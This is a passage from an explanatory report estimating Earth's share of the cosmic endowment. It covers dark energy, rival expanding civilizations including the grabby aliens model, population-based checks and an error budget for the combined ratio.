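In the models considered here, changing dark energy could lower Earth's share far more than it could raise it. Fading dark energy could reduce the share from near 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³⁵ or below. The worst case for an expanding civilization, a collapse in 20 billion years, raises the share by about one order of magnitude, counting both lost time and lost volume. Dark energy would have to be far more restrictive than in any of these models for Earth's resources to come close to what an expanding civilization could reach. Even a civilization that could never leave the Milky Way would have 2 × 10²⁰ times as much starlight as Earth receives.

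## What other civilizations would leave

A civilization from Earth would have the whole affectable universe, out to Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years, only if no other civilization claimed part of it first. Estimates of the share others would leave range from a few millionths to all of it.

### Where two expansions meet

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) compares the spread of these civilizations to bubbles forming during a phase transition, such as steam bubbles in boiling water. The civilizations start at random places and times, and each grows as a sphere until it runs into another. Civilizations that don't expand hardly affect the result, because the few that do end up with almost everything.

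Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated where two spheres meet if both grow at the same speed and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If they start together, the boundary is a flat plane halfway between them. If one starts earlier, it already has a radius R when the other sets out, and the frontiers then meet wherever

r₁ − r₂ = R,

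where r₁ and r₂ are the comoving distances from the earlier and later starting points. This surface is a hyperboloid, a bowl that curves around the latecomer.

A rival can limit humanity even if it starts outside the affectable universe. If two civilizations 30 billion light years apart set out today at nearly the speed of light, they could never reach each other's home galaxies, but they would still meet in the middle.

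Suppose astronomers see a rival 3 billion light years away just beginning to expand. The rival has kept expanding while that light travelled to Earth. If it expands at 90% of light speed, its frontier has covered 90% of the distance and is now 300 million light years from Earth. The table applies Olson's formula to this case, assuming that humanity sets out immediately and at the same speed.

| Speed of both, as a share of light speed | Share left of what humanity could otherwise reach | Share of the affectable universe |
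|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Humanity would reach the most if both sides could expand at up to about 75% of light speed. At higher speeds, it would lose more to the rival's head start than it would gain by moving faster. Olson concludes that almost any rival we could plausibly detect would limit humanity's expansion. Over a wide range of speeds, even a rival seen 8 billion light years away would leave humanity at most about twice as much as one just outside our supercluster. If the rival were seen 3 billion light years away, the two would avoid meeting only if neither could exceed about 8% of light speed.

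Two rivals that both appeared 3 billion light years away could enclose humanity completely. This would happen at expansion speeds above 76% of light speed if they were at right angles to each other in the sky, or above 29% if they were on opposite sides. These are the best cases for humanity, because they assume that astronomers detect each rival at the very start and that no others remain unseen.

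### The grabby aliens model

Nobody has seen an expanding civilization, so estimates of how common they are depend on indirect evidence. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilization grabby if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. In their model, the chance that one has started in a given small region by time t after the Big Bang is proportional to

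(t ÷ k)ⁿ,

unless another has already taken the region. The model's three parameters are the power n, the timescale k and the expansion speed.

The power n is estimated from the history of life on Earth. If evolution has to pass n "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all rises as the available time to the power n. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. On the rare planets where all the steps are completed, they divide the available time into intervals that are equal on average, including the time left over at the end. Earth's habitable span is about 5.4 billion years in this calculation. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for n and 3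 to 12 as a plausible range.

The value of k comes from treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. This requires only that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within ten million years.

We can estimate how fast grabby civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. They would typically look much larger than the full Moon, so slow ones would be hard to miss. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, which leaves little time to see them coming. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence against speeds below a third of light speed, and the paper concludes that the real speed is over half of light speed.

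With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization would end up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, which is about twice Ord's, the affectable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies. Each civilization would therefore get between 3 millionths and 8 ten-thousandths of these, a reduction of 3.1 to 5.6 orders of magnitude. Expanding at half the speed of light would account for 0.9 of those orders even without rivals.

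A simple check gives a similar answer. In a billion years at half the speed of light, a frontier advances about 500 million light years, or 3% of the affectable universe's radius. A sphere with that radius contains about 0.003% of the affectable universe's volume.

If nobody expanded from Earth, the nearest grabby civilization would have to cover the whole distance itself. Contact would then take roughly twice as long as if both expanded, or 400 million to 4 billion years. That civilization might therefore reach an Earth kept as a reservation before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and Earth's future would depend on what the newcomers chose to do with it.

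### Is humanity early?

The argument for grabby aliens is that they would explain why humanity has appeared so early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support life and evolution has several hard steps, nearly all civilizations should appear on old planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that humanity would be among the first 1% if planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years and the number of hard steps is more than about 1.5. With six steps, humanity would be among the first 11% even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years.

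Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. Once they have filled the universe, no young civilization can find itself in empty space, so any that does must have appeared before then. *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future* (2016) points out that self-destruction would not explain our early arrival. Even if civilizations always destroyed themselves, more of them would still appear later, so a typical one would still be late.

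The main objection is that our arrival may not be puzzlingly early. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, assumed that intelligent life appears between 4.5 and 6 billion years after its planet forms, with no hard-steps law. The average arrival date was then 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion, so today's date of 13.8 billion is slightly early but ordinary. Olson's assumption excludes late arrivals on the planets of small, long-lived stars, which is the point the two sides dispute. Strong flares and the loss of air might make such planets barren. Hanson and colleagues reply that this argument assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's, whereas many planets may be ocean worlds, where most of these dangers matter little.

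The hard-steps idea is also in doubt. Kipping notes that a 2025 paper by Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged it. Even if the idea is right, the estimated number of steps depends on how much longer Earth can support complex life. If that is 1.7 billion years, as some newer climate models allow for land plants, the second calculation gives 2.5 steps instead of 3.9. The timing of life's origin still suggests a higher number.

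Without hard steps, rivals might still exist but would probably take less. In Olson's scenarios where humanity's date is exactly average and expansion runs at 50% to 90% of light speed, a rough integration gives 6 to 70 expanding civilizations, over all time, in a volume the size of the affectable universe. This excludes a deliberately unrealistic scenario with very frequent mass extinctions. Each civilization would get about 1% to 16% of that volume, so the endowment would shrink by one or two orders of magnitude instead of three to six.

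### What an unaltered sky implies

A survey of about 100,000 nearby galaxies looked for the waste heat of civilizations using most of their galaxy's starlight and found none. This is good evidence against slow expansion from many places, but weak evidence against fast expansion. Of the civilizations that started expanding early enough for their light to have reached Earth by now, 73% would already be here if they expanded at 90% of light speed, leaving 27% that astronomers could see. At 99%, only 3% would be visible.

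Olson modeled 81 scenarios with different expansion speeds, rates of galaxy-wide extinction events and assumptions about how late humanity appeared. In one case where humanity appeared at an average time, astronomers with perfect telescopes should expect to see 35 expanding civilizations if the speed is a tenth of light speed, but only 0.013 if it is nine-tenths. At the higher speed, the expected number is below one in every scenario. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, likewise finds that the sky could look empty even if other civilizations had already filled a substantial part of the universe.

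Kipping asked how rare such civilizations must be for any untouched galaxies to remain. His model has three inputs: how often a galaxy produces a self-spreading technology, how fast it spreads, and the earliest date at which one could start. With an earliest start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and a speed of a tenth of light speed, half of the universe is full by now if one galaxy in a million has ever produced such a technology. At close to light speed, one galaxy in a billion is enough, or about five starts in a volume the size of the affectable universe. If starts were ten times as common, the filled share would rise from 50% to 99.9%.

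Readers of *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) objected that no civilization would gain anything from sending self-copying probes to other galaxies, and that nobody knows whether a machine could keep copying itself across such distances. The first objection is weak because it has to hold for every civilization. The second is stronger, but if such copying is impossible, humanity can't expand either.

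Humanity's existence in an untouched galaxy doesn't show that most galaxies are untouched, because new civilizations can arise only in the gaps that others haven't filled. Kipping considers what follows from the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that people should favor theories implying more observers in their position. Few civilizations like ours would exist if civilizations started very rarely, or so often that they left no room for new ones. Their number is greatest when 63% of the universe is full, so the assumption favors that case, in which the remaining gaps would soon close.

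The same principle affects how fast one should expect humanity to travel. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) shows that it divides the probability of each possible top speed v by v³, since slower expansion leaves more room for new civilizations to arise. Someone who began with even odds between 10% and 90% of light speed should then favor 10% by 729 to 1. At that speed, the reachable volume would be about a thousandth of what light could reach. Finding no expanding civilizations shifts the odds back toward higher speeds. By the paper's formulas, a search certain to detect every visible one would restore the original odds exactly if it found none, but no search so far comes close to that certainty.

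### The chance that nobody else is there

Humanity may have no rivals. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that people expect aliens mainly because they multiply best guesses and ignore how uncertain each guess is. In their example, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to their average of 0.1 gives 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty one. Letting each factor vary over its range gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

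"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates the number of civilizations in the Milky Way using a range of possible values for each factor. The most uncertain factor is how often life begins, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average result is 27 million civilizations per galaxy, yet there is a 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The lack of signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises this chance to 39%, and the lack of galaxies with obvious large-scale engineering raises it to 54%. If the absence of alien settlers here means that none ever spread through this part of the Milky Way, the chance rises to 85%.

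These percentages depend on how uncertain we should be about the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from published estimates, the chance that we are alone was only 10% before accounting for the fact that we see no other civilizations. The self-indication assumption would also lower the chance sharply, since it gives more weight to universes with many civilizations.

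A rival civilization that set out at nearly light speed 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang could take galaxies within humanity's reach, even starting from as far as 47 billion light years away. That distance is about the radius of the observable universe, so the observable universe is about the right region to consider for rivals, although it has 22 times the volume of the affectable universe.

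The chance that humanity is alone also limits how much rivals can reduce its average endowment. If that chance is 39%, the average is at least 39% of what it would be without rivals, even if humanity would get almost nothing in the other cases. This is a reduction of no more than 0.4 orders of magnitude. If the chance is 10%, the reduction is at most one order of magnitude. The average could fall by three to six orders of magnitude, as in the grabby aliens model, only if the chance of being alone were below about one in a thousand.

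## The combined ratio and its margin of error

Earth's share of the endowment is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ by power. Compared with that figure, its share is thousands of times larger by mass and between 24 and 26,000 times smaller by total energy. The table divides Earth's amount by the endowment's for each measure.

| Measure | Earth | Endowment | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, against heavy elements in stars | 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg | 4.8 × 10⁴⁸ kg | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
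| Mass, against stars | 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg | 3.2 × 10⁵⁰ kg | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Mass, against all ordinary matter | 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg | 6.5 × 10⁵¹ kg | 9 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Power | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W | 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | 4.4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Sunlight over a billion years, against all future starlight | 5.5 × 10³³ J | 3 × 10⁶⁴ J | 1.8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The same, against stars dropped into black holes | 5.5 × 10³³ J | 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ J | 3.4 × 10⁻³³ |
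| The same, against all ordinary matter dropped into black holes | 5.5 × 10³³ J | 3.3 × 10⁶⁷ J | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The figure for Earth's power comes from "Earth's share of the Sun's light", and the figure for its mass comes from "Earth's share of the solar system's matter". The figures for the endowment's mass and power come from "What the reachable region contains". The billion-year figure comes from "How long Earth stays habitable", and the energy totals come from "How long the universe's energy lasts". The black hole rows assume that matter releases 5.7% of its mass as energy.

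Earth's share by mass is larger than its share by power because Earth is compact and far from its star. It has three millionths of the Sun's mass but catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Most of that mass is rock that is of little use to people. The air, the oceans and the top kilometer of land together have only 6 × 10⁻³⁰ of the mass of the stars, which happens to be close to Earth's share by power.

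For Earth, the energy rows count only sunlight, although the planet also has its own fuel. The best long-term fuel is probably deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. By a rough calculation, fusing all of it would yield about 1.5 × 10³¹ joules, or 0.3% of the energy Earth will receive from the Sun in a billion years, so leaving it out makes no difference at this precision.

### Counting time twice

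Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years and the last stars will go out in about 100 trillion, so the ratio of the two lifetimes is about 10⁻⁵. One could multiply one of the shares in the table by this number to get a combined ratio.

A total in joules is power multiplied by time, so the energy rows already include how long the supply lasts. Multiplying 1.8 × 10⁻³¹ by the time ratio of 10⁻⁵ would count time twice and make Earth's share 100,000 times too small.

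The ratio in the power row needs a time factor to become a ratio of total energy, but 10⁻⁵ is the right factor only if both supplies stay constant, and starlight won't. If the stars kept emitting 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts for 100 trillion years, they would release 1.3 × 10⁶⁸ joules, over four times the energy contained in their entire mass.

The light they have left to give is about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules, which equals 24 billion years at their present output. The correct time factor is therefore one twenty-fourth:

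4.4 × 10⁻³⁰ × (1 ÷ 24) = 1.8 × 10⁻³¹.

One can also keep the 100 trillion years and use the average power over that time, which is 9.5 × 10⁴² watts, about 4,200 times less than today's. Then

(1.74 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 9.5 × 10⁴²) × 10⁻⁵ = 1.8 × 10⁻³¹,

which is the same answer.

Mass shares need no time factor, because a kilogram counts the same whenever someone uses it. Multiplying a mass share by an energy share would count the same matter twice, since the energy comes from that matter.

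### A check using people

Counting people instead of watts gives a much smaller gap. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that Earth could support at least a billion people at a time for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.

The usual figure for the stars is 10³⁵ lives, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage posted on the forum LessWrong as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom assumed that one star in ten has a planet that is or could be made habitable, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. The 2 × 10²⁰ stars in reach would then have 2 × 10¹⁹ such planets, supporting 2 × 10³⁵ lives. Earth's share would be 5 × 10⁻²⁰, ten orders of magnitude larger than its share by power.

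The billion people and the billion years appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, leaving one planet divided by the number of planets. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) objects that a billion people is fewer than almost any published estimate of what Earth can support. A higher number would change the totals but not the ratio, as long as the same number applied to every planet.

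The two gaps can be reconciled exactly. A planet like Earth catches 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its star's light, and nine stars in ten have no settled planet at all. The endowment's light is also only about half of what 2 × 10²⁰ copies of the Sun would give, which raises Earth's share by a factor of 1.9. So

5 × 10⁻²⁰ × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 0.1 × 1.9 = 4.3 × 10⁻³⁰,

which matches the power row to within rounding. The population gap is smaller because the settlers in this scenario leave nearly all of the light and matter unused.

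Bostrom's 2013 paper has a lower figure for the stars, 10³⁴ years of human life. It assumes that only one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, and it also counts fewer stars. Since 10¹⁶ lives on Earth are 10¹⁸ years of life, Earth's share comes to 10⁻¹⁶. (Dividing lives by years of life would be wrong by a factor of 100.)

Other assumptions widen the gap. According to Bostrom, dismantling uninhabitable planets and building new Earths from the material would add at least a couple of orders of magnitude. Living inside O'Neill cylinders, large rotating space habitats, would add many more. If people could exist as computer programs, the total would be at least 10⁵⁸ lives. Earth's share would then be 10⁻⁴², far smaller than its share of any resource, but this figure includes computer programs elsewhere while counting only the 10¹⁶ biological lives on Earth.

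Newberry estimates how many digital people Earth and the affectable universe could each support. If 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth powered digital people about as efficiently as food powers a brain, the planet could support 140 trillion of them. By the same method, the affectable universe could support about 10⁴⁴. Earth's share is again close to 10⁻³⁰, as expected when population is proportional to light.

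Newberry's figures for biological people also put Earth's share at about 10⁻³⁰, once an arithmetic error is corrected. Newberry starts with 11 billion people on Earth and scales up by sunlight to 2 × 10¹⁹ in the solar system. Multiplying by the Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars should then give 2 × 10³⁰, but Newberry gives 10²⁵. The figure of 10³⁵ for the affectable universe carries the same error and should be about 10⁴⁰.

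Newberry's totals over all time also assume that these populations last for about a trillion years. At their present output, stars would emit all their remaining light in about a fortieth of that time. Most of those people would therefore need another source of energy, and Newberry mentions black holes as a possibility.

Lives may also be a poor unit. A commenter under the LessWrong post points out that digital beings might be copyable, practically immortal or organized in swarms, with no clear individuals to count. Measuring in watts and kilograms avoids that problem but leaves open how anyone would use the energy and matter.

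### The error budget

The next table lists how far each uncertainty could move Earth's share, in orders of magnitude. A plus sign means a larger share for Earth. The ranges for speed and delay come from "How far an expanding civilization could travel", the range for dark energy from "What changes if dark energy is not constant", and the range for rivals from "What other civilizations would leave".

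| Source of error | Shift in Earth's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | under 0.01 either way | Measured |
| Size of the reachable region, if dark energy is constant | about 0.1 either way | Measured |
| Galaxy census and total starlight | about 0.5 either way | Measured |
| Delay of up to a billion years | 0 to +0.1 | Modelled |
| Earth's habitable lifespan | −0.3 to +0.3 | Modelled |
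| Changing dark energy | −5.1 to +0.9 | Modelled |
| How much matter is usable, and how well | −3.9 to 0 | Known physics, guessed engineering |
| How long people on Earth survive | −3 to 0 | Guess |
| Travel speed | 0 to +4 | Guess |
| Rival civilizations | 0 to +5.6 | Guess |

Earth's lifespan, the survival of its people and the efficiency of black holes affect only the energy rows of the first table. The −5.1 for dark energy applies to matter, because most stars would burn out before anyone reached the extra volume.

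If we treat the measured errors as independent, they combine to √(0.5² + 0.1²), or about half an order of magnitude. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about total starlight. Uncertainty about the number of galaxies hardly matters here, because any missing galaxies would be faint.

Star counts are a less reliable starting point, ranging from Arbital's 4 × 10²⁰ to 10²³ at the top of Ord's range. Assuming 10²³ stars, each with the Sun's output, would overstate the endowment's power about a thousandfold. That is an error of three orders of magnitude, when the real uncertainty is about half an order of magnitude.

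Delay is the smallest of the modelled errors. A civilization that waited a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, or 0.0001 orders of magnitude. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised a civilization's chance of surviving until launch by just one part in 5 billion. The error becomes large only after tens of billions of years. A civilization that waited 150 billion years would lose everything outside the Local Group, or about 8.5 orders of magnitude.

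Climate models put the end of Earth's habitability between roughly half a billion and 1.8 billion years from now. People might not last that long: Newberry cautiously estimates that a humanity that stays on Earth would survive for a million years, based partly on how long other mammal species have lasted. That would cut Earth's lifetime energy by three orders of magnitude. The estimate is closer to a lower bound than a prediction, because Newberry adds that technology could protect people for hundreds of millions of years longer.

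Of the modelled errors, dark energy has the widest range, but the −5.1 comes from extending a formula far beyond the data, so it is much less trustworthy than the climate models.

Any figure for how fast a probe can cross intergalactic space is a guess, because no one has built such a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They admit that the first is much easier. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites their study as a striking example. Such work can show that a speed is possible in principle, but it can't provide an error bar for the speed a civilization would actually reach.

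The effect of rival civilizations is even harder to estimate, because the only evidence is one inhabited planet and an apparently empty sky. When a reader of the LessWrong post raised the grabby aliens model, the reply was "Sure, divide by 1000 or something". A factor of 1000 is about the smallest loss that model implies.

It would be a mistake to add up the whole column, because some entries overlap:

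- The grabby aliens model already includes expansion at less than the speed of light, so adding a separate penalty for speed would count it twice.
- Fading dark energy would add little to humanity's territory if rivals had already taken the extra space.

Two unlikely extremes show how wide the range is. If rivals left humanity only 10⁵ galaxies, the fewest in the grabby aliens model, Earth's share by power would be about 10⁻²⁴, or a trillionth of a trillionth. Earth's share of the total energy would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ if a civilization had no rivals, got energy from matter at the theoretical maximum efficiency of 42%, and kept gathering matter for 100 trillion years while dark energy faded.

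### Redrawing the boundaries

These figures assume that humanity keeps only Earth and that an expanding civilization can travel between galaxies. Changing either assumption changes the ratio much more than the measurement errors do. The table gives humanity's share, measured by power, for three sizes of reservation and three limits on expansion.

| What humanity keeps | Expansion stops at the solar system | Expansion stops at the Milky Way | Expansion fills the affectable universe |
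|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| All of the Sun's light | 1 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| All of the Milky Way's light | | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |

Keeping the whole solar system instead of only Earth would raise humanity's share of the energy by 9.3 orders of magnitude. It would raise the share of the matter by 5.5 orders, a smaller gain because Earth has a larger share of the matter than of the energy. Keeping only part of the solar system's resources would also make a large difference, since a millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times what Earth receives.

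A custodian could also extend a reservation in time instead of space. If it supplied Earth with artificial light until the last stars went out, Earth would receive 100,000 times as much energy in total, and its share of all future starlight would rise from 1.8 × 10⁻³¹ to 1.8 × 10⁻²⁶.

The limit on expansion affects Earth's share about as much as the size of the reservation does. If travel between galaxies is impossible, Earth's share is 4 × 10⁻²¹, nine orders of magnitude larger than if it is possible. The evidence that people could travel a given distance weakens as the distance grows. Newberry points out that spacecraft have visited much of the solar system and that the two Voyager probes have entered interstellar space. Only calculations support travel between galaxies, and Newberry thinks they should count for less, but still count for something. Ord suggests that if the fastest workable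 ships are much slower than light, the right denominator is the "settleable universe", the region those ships could reach and settle.

The denominator can also depend on what the resources are for. Some projects need all their matter in one place, held together by gravity. For these, Ord gives a lower bound of one large cluster, such as the Virgo cluster, which has roughly 1,000 galaxies. His generous upper bound is about 2 billion galaxies, because nothing beyond half the maximum distance could be brought back. Earth's share of the cluster is 4 × 10⁻²⁴ if the cluster's galaxies are as bright as the Milky Way. Its share of everything within half the maximum distance is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁹.

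With uncertainties this large, the method of averaging also matters. Suppose there is an even chance that travel between galaxies works, and that expansion otherwise stops at the Milky Way. The average of Earth's two possible shares is 2 × 10⁻²¹, nearly all of it from the Milky Way case. Dividing Earth's sunlight by the average power within reach, which is about half that of the affectable universe, gives only 9 × 10⁻³⁰. The second figure is the relevant one for comparing expected amounts of resources.

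Calculated that way, the ratio stays small even for a skeptic. Newberry describes a reader who gives humanity no chance of settling the galaxy and only one chance in 10,000 of settling the solar system. With those odds, the average power within humanity's reach is 3.8 × 10²² watts, and Earth's sunlight is about five millionths of that.
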